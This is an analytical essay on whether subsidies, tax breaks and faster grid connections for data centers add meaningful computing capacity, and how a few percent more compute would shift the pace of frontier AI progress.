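Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. They model a single data center, which is too small to train a frontier model, and do not estimate how many companies would build under different tax rules. They still advise governments to shorten the wait for permits and grid connections rather than spend "scarce public funds on a lucrative industry."

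Avery Frank, an analyst at a free-market think tank in Missouri, reaches the same conclusion in RedState's *Should We Be Handing Out Subsidies to Data Center Developers?*. The largest technology companies agreed to supply and pay for their own power for AI data centers, which Frank takes as a sign that they are short of electricity and time, not cash. They may also have agreed because of political pressure, but companies that needed every dollar would probably have resisted.

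### What happened with earlier investment tax breaks

Research on other industries gives a better idea of the effects of a nationwide tax break. Economist Austan Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998) examined several decades of American tax credits for business equipment and found that a 10 percent credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so much of the benefit went to the sellers. Prices rose most where suppliers had long order backlogs or little competition from imports. AI chips are in a similar position whenever demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia dominates the market and relies on one company, TSMC, to make its most advanced chips.

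*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Eric Zwick and James Mahon, 2017) estimates that earlier versions of the immediate write-off raised eligible investment by about 10 percent between 2001 and 2004, and by about 17 percent between 2008 and 2010. The paper uses tax data from more than 120,000 companies. It compares industries that buy long-lived equipment with industries that buy short-lived equipment, because companies gain more from a write-off if they would otherwise have to spread their deductions over many years.

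Both periods included a recession, when many equipment makers had idle factories and could fill new orders without raising prices. A tax break during an AI boom may have a smaller effect. Servers also have a short life for tax purposes, which reduces the gain from deducting their cost at once.

Zwick and Mahon also found that small companies responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Companies responded when the policy gave them cash right away, but not when the benefit came only in later years. The hyperscalers are among the largest companies in the world and have plenty of cash, so they would probably respond less than average.

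### Virginia's exemption as an example

In fiscal 2025, Virginia's data center operators bought $33.2 billion of tax-exempt equipment, saving about 5.9 percent of the purchase price. How much computing capacity the exemption added depends on whether suppliers could produce more equipment.

The first three rows of the table are based on the assumptions that every state offers the same exemption, so no company moves because of it, and that companies have a fixed budget for equipment and tax combined. If they had to pay the tax, their $33.2 billion would buy only $31.4 billion of equipment. In the last row, only Virginia offers the exemption, and companies build the same total number of data centers but move some of them to Virginia.

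| Situation | Extra equipment in Virginia | Extra equipment nationwide | Who gets most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers can fill every order at the same price | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | Data center owners |
| Suppliers produce 1 percent more when prices rise 1 percent | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | Owners and suppliers, about equally |
| Suppliers can't produce more | None | None | Suppliers, if they raise prices |
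| Projects only move between states, and 90 percent of Virginia's depend on the exemption | $29.9 billion | None | Data center owners |

*The nationwide column counts only the effect of equipment purchases in Virginia.*

Nvidia puts the cost of chips and related equipment at $35 billion per gigawatt, so $1.8 billion would pay for about 50 megawatts of AI computing. The true amount would be lower because some of the exempt equipment is for cooling or ordinary cloud services. Governments would lose $1.8 billion in tax, so under these assumptions each dollar of lost revenue buys one dollar of equipment. If companies are twice as sensitive to the price, the exemption adds about $3.6 billion of equipment.

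When suppliers can't produce more, the exemption lets every company offer more money for the same number of chips. Nvidia may raise its prices, or it may keep them the same and decide which customers have to wait, in which case data center owners keep the tax savings. A single state's exemption could attract chips to that state, but only by taking them from elsewhere.

Supply is more flexible over a longer period because higher profits and longer queues give chip makers a reason to build more factories. These take years to complete, so an exemption introduced during a shortage might add almost nothing in its first year and more several years later. The tax credit for chip factories, by contrast, pays for new supply directly. If a lack of chips limits AI, a dollar of that credit could add more computing than a dollar off the price of servers, provided that the credit supports a factory that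 makes AI chips and would not exist otherwise.

Chips may also be available when power is not. Cheaper servers would then only increase competition for grid connections and gas turbines.

### When the subsidy goes to AI users

Some governments subsidize the companies that use AI models instead of those that build data centers. In two recent economic models, the benefit can still go to someone other than the subsidized companies.

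*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) considers a market in which one company owns an AI model and two competing businesses pay to adapt it with their own data. When the government pays part of the owner's computing costs, the owner charges less for adaptation, so the businesses use more data and offer better products. Consumers always gain, and in some cases the owner and the businesses also make more profit.

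In the model, consumers gain more than the government spends only if computing and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too large. Actual subsidies can be large. Beijing covers up to 30 percent of some companies' computing bills, and Shenzhen covers up to 50 percent. The model also assumes that the owner can always obtain more computing, though at a rising cost. If the owner had no spare chips, it could not serve the extra demand and would have little reason to lower its price.

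Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, find that a subsidy can leave a business worse off if it builds an application on another company's AI model. The business learns how to get good results from that model, which makes it less likely to switch to a rival later, so the model's developer may charge a low fee at first to encourage use. If the government pays part of the fee, the business will use the model a good deal even at a high price, and the developer may charge more.

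In the numerical example, the developer's low fee is 0.8 per unit of use and its high fee is 2.5. A subsidy of 0.5 can make the developer switch from the low fee to the high one. The business then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8, and uses the model less. This happens only when the low fee was barely worthwhile for the developer. In other cases, the same subsidy leads the developer to share more technical information, and the business and its customers benefit.

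Xu and colleagues do not apply their result to data center construction, which they say needs a separate analysis. A cloud provider with few competitors could still respond in a similar way to vouchers for computing time. A public program can limit this risk by negotiating the price before it offers the subsidy, or by running its own computers.

### When companies can't borrow enough

Carnegie's model assumes that a hyperscaler pays for the data center from its own cash flow. AI developers and smaller cloud companies often have to borrow, and a tax break can have a much larger effect on them.

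Suppose a company has $2 billion of its own money and wants to buy as many servers as possible. A lender will cover 80 percent of the pre-tax price but none of the sales tax, because it could not recover the tax by reselling the servers. For every $1 billion of servers, the company has to pay $200 million itself, plus $60 million if the state charges 6 percent sales tax.

| | With sales tax | With the exemption |
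|---|---|---|
| Company's own money needed per $1 billion of servers | $260 million | $200 million |
| Servers it can buy with $2 billion of its own money | $7.7 billion | $10 billion |

A 6 percent tax break lets this company buy 30 percent more servers. The effect is much smaller if the lender also covers the tax or if shareholders are willing to invest more. If chips are scarce, the company's extra servers use chips that other buyers would have bought, so the subsidy changes who has the computing power without increasing the total.

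Delays also cost these companies more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that borrowers often have to arrange financing before construction, so they may owe interest while a finished building has no power yet. A long enough delay can make the deal collapse.

A developer that loses money can't use the immediate write-off. A profitable cloud company could buy the servers instead, claim the write-off, and rent the servers to the developer at a lower price, but the developer would get much of the benefit only if competition were strong.

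A loan guarantee can determine whether a data center gets built. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, the owner needed $1.7 billion of its own money without a guarantee and $1 billion with one. An owner with only $1 billion could build it only with the guarantee, so all of the data center's computing capacity would be additional, unless another company would have used the same chips and power.

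## Public support for electricity supply

Making servers cheaper adds no computing capacity until there is power to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. When companies are short of electricity, helping them get it sooner can add more computing capacity than a tax break, and some of that help costs the government almost nothing.

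Time to power is the time from a data center's approval until its chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it averages about 24 months in the United States, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude earlier planning and getting permits for the land. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while Colt opened a smaller one in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

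### Why power takes so long

A large data center usually needs a utility's approval to draw power from the grid. Engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the utility may then have to build new ones. Power plants go through a similar review before they can sell electricity. Requests pile up because each new connection affects how much capacity is left for the others, and because some developers apply at several sites but intend to build at only one. In much of Britain, a connection can take five years or more.

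Utilities also have to wait for equipment, above all transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Demand for transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine (2026). Power Magazine cites an estimate that the supply of large transformers fell 30 percent short of US demand in 2025. Some makers of switchgear, which cuts off the current when there is a fault, have already sold their output through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

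Gas turbine makers are even further behind. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted worldwide orders of 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had about 100 gigawatts under contract in spring 2026 and was working toward producing 20 gigawatts a year, according to AlphaStreet's *GE Vernova Inc GEV Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, filling the contracts would take about five years. About a fifth of the contracted capacity is explicitly for data centers. Its competitor Mitsubishi Power has full order books through 2030, its regional head said in an interview for S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

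| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 5 to 6 years | S&P Global, Wood Mackenzie |
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | Utility Dive, a trade publication |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years on average in mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
| The largest transformers | 3 to 5 years | The Next Web |

Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives a more optimistic estimate of the wait for transformers, at over 12 months for most large units and over 24 months for the biggest.

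Developers who can't wait for the grid often burn gas on site to generate their own power. Many do this only until they get a grid connection. Small turbines arrive years before large ones, and some developers are buying used ones, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Power from small turbines tends to cost more, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual US price if that lets it start a year sooner.

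The price of a power plant rarely holds up an AI data center. Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2019, and estimates that they make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of an efficient gas plant. At those figures, a one-gigawatt plant would cost $2 to $3 billion, compared with $50 to $60 billion for the data center it supplies. An AI company can afford to outbid almost anyone for a turbine. Subsidizing the purchase would not enable factories to deliver more turbines next year.

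### Loans, tax credits and factories

The best-known federal loan for AI power is the $1 billion that the Department of Energy lent in 2025 to Constellation, the largest American owner of nuclear plants, to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019 and is separate from the one that partly melted down in 1979. Microsoft has agreed to buy its power. By September 2026, federal regulators had finished their environmental review but still had to approve changes to the license, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation said that it was ahead of schedule and would return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027.

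At Nvidia's quoted price, the reactor's 835 megawatts could run about $29 billion of AI equipment. If the loan brought the reactor back even a few months earlier, it probably did more for computing than a tax break of the same cost. But Constellation announced the restart in 2024, the year before it got the loan, so the loan probably made the project cheaper but didn't determine whether it went ahead. If the government charged one percentage point less than private lenders, Constellation would save about $10 million a year.

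A decision by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, may have helped more. FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). These rights cover about nine-tenths of the reactor's output, and the transfer cost taxpayers nothing.

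Federal tax credits also lower the cost of power. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 survey of these credits lists one that pays existing nuclear plants up to 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour through 2032. The credit can shrink when a plant sells its power for more than 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a plant that sells to a data center at a high price may get little. Another credit covered at least 30 percent of the cost of large batteries for companies that met its labor rules, and data center owners could claim it themselves. Batteries can shorten a data center's wait for power if they let it stop drawing from the grid at busy times.

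Governments could also pay for transformer factories, or promise to buy some of the output so that manufacturers worry less about the AI boom ending. This would take years to help, and some of the money would go to factories that companies were building anyway. Rystad Energy expects manufacturers to open nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity in 2026, most of all in the United States. (A gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt.)

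The Institute for Progress's proposal to put data centers at the front of suppliers' queues would work faster, but it would not produce any more transformers. It could speed up AI at little cost to the budget while delaying other customers' construction projects, perhaps including a hospital or a housing development.

### Connection rules and permits

Officials can also shorten the wait by changing the rules for connecting to the grid. In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to improve their rules for data centers and other large users. One commissioner warned that the commission would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The orders did less than the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

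PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, proposed cutting power to large users during shortages if they had not supplied new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed reviewing large users and power plants together in a single one-year study (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

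FERC also approved a faster review process for MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. The projects waiting there total about 125 gigawatts of power plants and storage, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*. The grid will gain much less than that, because developers withdraw many projects before building them.

Making applications easier can also delay projects. In September, Texas regulators dropped a proposed nonrefundable connection fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). This helps each developer, but fees and deadlines also discourage people from reserving power they may never use. Weakening them could make serious projects wait longer.

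Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend letting data centers connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. A 100-megawatt data center that had to shut down for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6 percent of its operating time, or about $14 million of revenue in the first year, far less than the $550 million that a year's delay would cost it. Utilities build much of the grid for a few hours of peak demand, so such agreements can free up capacity without new lines or power plants.

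A government that gives data centers faster permits is subsidizing them, even though the help doesn't appear in any budget. In Carnegie's model, saving three months is worth about half as much to the owner as the typical state tax breaks. Other people may be worse off, such as neighbors who have less time to object or applicants who move down the queue. If the government speeds up permits for every industry, it doesn't favor data centers, but their chips still come online sooner. A state that repealed its tax break and sped up its permits could therefore end up with more computing capacity than before.

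### Federal land in late 2026

The Trump administration has tried to use federal land as another shortcut. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the land in the western states, approved its first AI data center. The bureau amended a developer's permit for a solar farm near Boulder City, Nevada, to allow an 80-acre data center, and did not prepare a new environmental review. The city had already voted against hosting the project on city land.

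In September, an administrative judge at the Interior Department froze the approval after finding that the bureau had probably been wrong to treat a solar farm and a data center as much the same project. The bureau then asked to withdraw its approval and reconsider, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*. Groetzinger, who works for a conservation group critical of the administration, points out that the law behind these permits lists uses such as pipelines, power lines and roads, but not data centers. The bureau could instead use leases, as it does for marinas and other businesses.

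The bureau has at least 16 more applications. It has also asked its state directors to look for suitable land, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026). The Energy Department's sites are further along, but construction at Paducah will take until 2031. Offering federal land has therefore done little so far to get data centers power sooner, and a developer with an approved site may still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

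### What three months could add

Suppose the world's compute doubles every six months, and public action lets a tenth of all data center capacity open three months early. In three months, compute grows by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. At any given time, the tenth that runs ahead of schedule is therefore 1.41 times as large as it would otherwise be:

total compute = 0.9 + (0.1 × 1.41) = 1.041

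The world has about 4 percent more compute than it would without the government's help. If compute doubled only once a year, the gain would be about 2 percent. The gain lasts only while new data centers keep opening early. If the government stopped helping, the gain would disappear within three months, because by then the data centers that opened early would have been open anyway.

The gain also disappears if chips are scarcer than power. Suppose manufacturers deliver enough chips each month to fill one gigawatt of data centers. If companies have power for only 0.8 gigawatts, some chips sit in storage until a new site opens. If companies have power for 1.2 gigawatts, every chip already has a place to run, so a site that opens early can only take chips from another site, and the total number of chips running stays the same.

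The table compares this with a 6 percent sales tax exemption, using the earlier assumption that companies have a fixed budget for equipment and tax.

| What companies lack most | Effect of the tax exemption | Effect of opening a tenth of capacity three months early |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Almost none | About 4 percent more compute |
| Chips | Almost none at first | None |
| Money | About 6 percent more new equipment | Little |

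The long waits for turbines and transformers suggest that power is the scarcest input for many companies. An investment analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for AI chips will find customers, "whatever the power costs". But companies face different shortages, and one that gets enough power may then run short of chips. The 4 percent figure is therefore an approximate upper limit on what such a policy could add, not a forecast.

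### Who pays for the grid

Utilities usually recover the cost of new lines and substations from all their customers. Whether a new data center raises household bills depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve it. Suppose a utility has yearly grid costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 5 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving them adds $200 million a year, the average falls to 8 cents and existing customers pay less. If it adds $800 million, the average rises to 12 cents and households pay part of the data centers' costs.

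Data centers can also raise the price of power by competing for it. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is high, and the cost reaches households through their bills. For the year starting in June 2025, the price it pays rose to about $270 per megawatt-day, from about $29 a year earlier, partly because of expected demand from data centers.

Supporters of data centers think fears about higher bills are exaggerated. C3 News Mag's *Foreword for Speed to Power*, by the president of the National Taxpayers Union, notes that the average electricity price across all customers has fallen in states where demand grew a lot. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because large users normally pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. If households pay 16 cents and data centers pay 8, and the data centers' share of power rises from 10 to 30 percent, the average falls from 15.2 to 13.6 cents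 even though nobody's price has changed. Data centers may also choose states where power is already plentiful and cheap.

Google, Amazon, Meta and other companies have signed the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to build or buy new power and pay for grid improvements. Google and Amazon have since signed 20-year contracts that support almost 1.1 gigawatts of nuclear expansion, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). Such contracts protect households best if the new supply arrives before the data centers open. Otherwise, the data centers compete with everyone else for existing power until it arrives.

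### Virginia's electricity tax

Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), data centers pay $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they use. The tax began in July 2026 and is due to end in June 2028. It also covers power that companies generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by burning gas on site. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess to the companies in proportion to what they paid.

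A 100-megawatt data center running at full power would owe about $9.6 million a year in tax, or $19 million over the two years. Losing a month of operation would cost its owner more than that, so the tax is unlikely to slow construction much. Even at its $600 million limit, the tax would recover less than a third of the $1.94 billion that data centers saved through the sales tax exemption in fiscal 2025.

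The tax has also raised less than expected, with the state collecting about $26 million for July and August instead of about $100 million, according to Scott (2026) in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. That corresponds to an average demand of 1.6 gigawatts, when officials had expected about 6. Late payments or reporting problems are a more likely explanation than idle data centers.

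Virginia's tax revenue from data center electricity goes into the state's general budget, so it does not directly lower anyone's electricity bill. In the opinion column *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) writes that the revenue helps pay for cheaper health insurance for 200,000 Virginians, but warns that the state may come to depend on it and want more data centers.

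### Power plants after the boom

Supporters of public money for electricity argue that, unlike a sales tax exemption, it pays for infrastructure people will need whatever happens to AI. A server may be out of date in three to five years, but the Three Mile Island reactor's license would run until 2034, and Constellation wants to keep it running until 2054. If demand for AI collapsed, the reactor could supply homes, factories and electric cars.

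This argument works best for power plants and lines that serve the wider grid. A gas plant with no grid connection can't supply anyone else if its data center closes, and a new line to a remote site might have no other users. Households could also face higher bills if AI demand collapsed, because the utility would have fewer customers to cover the cost of what it had built. A utility can reduce that risk by making data centers pay for a minimum amount of power over many years, whether they use it or not.

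People who want to slow AI down may find it harder to oppose power that serves everyone than a tax break for servers. Blocking a new power plant might delay some data centers, but it would also raise prices for households and make it harder to replace old coal plants. A government could avoid that conflict by supporting new supply for the grid without giving data centers priority for connections.

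## How much faster AI improves with more computing capacity

If public support added a few percent to the world's compute, how much sooner AI improved would depend on how AI developers used the extra chips and how much of their progress comes from compute.

### What developers do with more chips

The simplest use of more chips is a larger training run, in which a developer can build a bigger model, train it on more data, or let it practice tasks for longer. Gan cites research showing that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

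Developers also need chips for experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, tries it on a small model, and keeps it if it works. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic has called such discoveries "compute multipliers". If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, it helps training as much as doubling the number of chips would. Cotra, who works at METR, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and all the multipliers found so far.

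Developers also increasingly use AI models to write research code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides rare data on this practice. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12 percent of the company's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that by August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based this figure on about 15,000 tasks from its work records, but Claude itself rated how much of each kind of task AI performed.

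Many of the remaining chips serve customers. Answering a customer's question does little to improve the next model, but the customer's payment helps buy more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. A data center that only serves customers can therefore speed up AI progress a year or two later if it makes a profit, or immediately if it frees other chips for research.

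### A formula for research speed

In the November 2026 paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes the link between compute and progress with one equation:

speed of progress = productivity of current models × (research share × total compute)^ε

The research share is the fraction of a developer's compute used to train better models and find better methods. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by one percent. Gan sets it at one half, so a developer needs four times as much research compute to double the pace of its research. The first term represents the help AI gives researchers. It grows tenfold over the 18 months Gan studies, which run from the automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts.

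Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With an elasticity of one half, compute growth alone doubles the speed of research every year.

Few of these numbers are measurements. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, as in Gan's other paper. Gan lists the elasticity, the tenfold rise in productivity and the safety share as assumptions, and calls the whole exercise an illustrative scenario.

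Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, or doubling every seven and a half months. If each dollar buys more computing every year, compute is growing faster than spending.

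How developers divide their compute is less certain. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a developer that is not holding back spends 66 percent of its compute on capability research. Gan's split also implies that safety gets 9 percent of all research compute, whereas Anthropic reported about 6 percent for one week in July.

### Turning extra compute into days

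Because compute grows so quickly, a developer with slightly more of it is only slightly ahead of schedule. The lead is

days ahead = doubling time in days × log₂(1 + extra compute)

Suppose a subsidy permanently raises compute 5 percent above what it would otherwise have been. The base-2 logarithm of 1.05 is about 0.07, so the increase is about 7 percent of a doubling. If compute doubles every 183 days, it reaches any given level about 13 days earlier than it would without the subsidy.

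AI capabilities don't immediately move ahead by 13 days. The developer still has the same model on the day the extra chips arrive, and its lead builds up as research goes faster. Gan's equations also give the date when a developer reaches a milestone that would otherwise be 18 months away. If p is the extra compute, so that 5 percent is 0.05, the number of months T satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / √(1 + p)

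| Lasting rise in compute | Compute ahead of schedule by | Research faster by | 18-month milestone earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 days | 0.5 percent | 2 days |
| 5 percent | 13 days | 2.5 percent | 8 days |
| 20 percent | 48 days | 9.5 percent | 31 days |

For more distant milestones, the values in the last column get closer to those in the second. If getting power to data centers sooner added 4 percent to compute, which was the upper limit in the earlier example, a milestone 18 months away would arrive about a week early.

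The next table shows the effect of a 5 percent rise in compute under other assumptions. In every row, the milestone would be 18 months away without the rise.

| Compute doubles every | Research elasticity | Compute ahead of schedule by | Research faster by | Milestone earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 13 days | 1.2 percent | 5 days |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 13 days | 2.5 percent | 8 days |
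| 6 months | 1 | 13 days | 5 percent | 11 days |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 26 days | 2.5 percent | 10 days |
| 12 months | 1 | 26 days | 5 percent | 16 days |

A subsidy saves a developer more time when compute is growing more slowly, because the developer would otherwise have waited longer for the same number of chips. Subsidies would therefore matter more if private investment in AI slowed down.

The rise in computing capacity also has to last. If a government pays for a batch of chips equal to 5 percent of today's total and then stops, the batch will be only 2.5 percent of the total after six months and 1.25 percent after a year. Frontier AI companies must also get a proportionate share of the chips. A subsidized data center that stores company records adds to a state's computing capacity but does not speed up the next frontier model.

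Developers can get the same effect without a subsidy by giving research a larger share of their chips. A developer that raises this share from 50 to 52.5 percent has 5 percent more research compute. In Gan's model, cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the milestone from 18 months to 22.1 months. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer that agrees to slow down cuts its share from 66 to 20 percent. At an elasticity of one half, that would slow research by 45 percent, far more than any plausible subsidy would speed it up.

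The tables assume that developers keep the same share of their compute for research when they get more chips. In Gan's own account of how they choose that share, three developers compete for a commercial prize, and each weighs a better chance of winning against the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. The chance and the risk both depend on the amount of research compute, regardless of its share of the total. The equations therefore imply that developers with 5 percent more chips would cut their research share from 50 to 47.6 percent and progress no faster than before.

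This odd result comes from a simplification. In Gan's model, developers gain nothing from serving customers when they choose what share of their chips to use for research, so only the fear of catastrophe stops them from using more. Real developers have to divide their chips between research and paying customers, and extra chips let them do more of both, so a fixed research share is probably closer to what they would choose.

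### How contested the elasticity is

Other researchers have chosen similar values for the elasticity. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. In that formula, 5 percent more compute speeds up progress in methods by 2.2 percent. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, which again gives an elasticity of one half. These are informed guesses by people who know one another's work, so their agreement is weak evidence.

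Cotra's reasoning allows a rough check of whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. If it has, it must have sped up the discovery of better methods even more, perhaps two to three times, because methods are only one of the two factors in capability. If labor has an exponent of one half and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

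*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role by assuming that better methods come only from experiments, which require compute. The paper calls this assumption plausible, and convenient because it keeps the forecast simple. If the assumption is right, slower growth in compute would hold back both training runs and the discovery of new methods.

The elasticity also depends on whether labor can replace compute. A researcher might work out on paper which of ten ideas is best and run one experiment instead of ten. But if nobody can predict which ideas will work on a large model, untested ideas pile up until chips become available. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to estimate how easily labor and compute replace each other. They found that the two replace each other easily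 in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for frontier experiments. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to show which version is right.

Subsidies would speed up AI progress more over time if AI came to produce far more ideas than a company can test. The number of chips would then limit the pace of progress, and the elasticity would approach one, meaning that 1% more computing capacity would make progress about 1% faster.

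Automation could also raise the elasticity in another way. Automated researchers run on chips, so doubling the chips could double both the research workforce and the experiments. Both exponents in Greenblatt's formula would then apply, and they add up to one. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for researchers working in parallel and repeating one another's discoveries, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Shortages of high-quality data and of people for tasks that AI still can't do, both listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), could also keep the elasticity down.

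### Evidence from the leading developers

More compute and better methods have both contributed a great deal to past AI progress. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that, about every eight months, better methods had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. If training compute doubles every six months, the combined effect is equal to 3.5 doublings of compute a year, two from more compute and 1.5 from better methods.

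This gives a second way to convert compute into time. If methods improve at the same rate as before, a training run with 5 percent more compute is about seven days ahead, close to the eight days from Gan's equations. If AI is now making methods improve much faster, an extra chip saves less time. If overall progress is twice as fast, the same 5 percent puts a training run only about four days ahead.

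Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of its four measures show an acceleration. But developers introduced several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, so the trend doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from heavier use of chips.

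The most detailed evidence on AI as a researcher comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

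The finding is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. Compute still matters, but if it keeps doubling every six months, it produces steady progress, and something else has to explain the speedup.

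METR also ruled out only training compute as an explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that compute for experiments probably grew as well. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a sensible company will also want to run twice as many tests. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed of research, while labor alone would have to rise 3.5-fold.

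When labor and compute grow at the same rate, the exponents attribute 55 percent of the combined effect to labor and 45 percent to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to the extra compute, leaving 20 percent for other causes. Tadepalli also quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But the calculation infers how much compute grew from what a sensible company would do. If chips became scarce or expensive as Anthropic bought more, compute grew less than the calculation assumes, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration.

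A change in training methods may also explain METR's evidence more simply. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same change, made a year later. METR's lower figure for all developers combined fits this explanation. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that although the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, the unreleased models in METR's data show a lasting acceleration.

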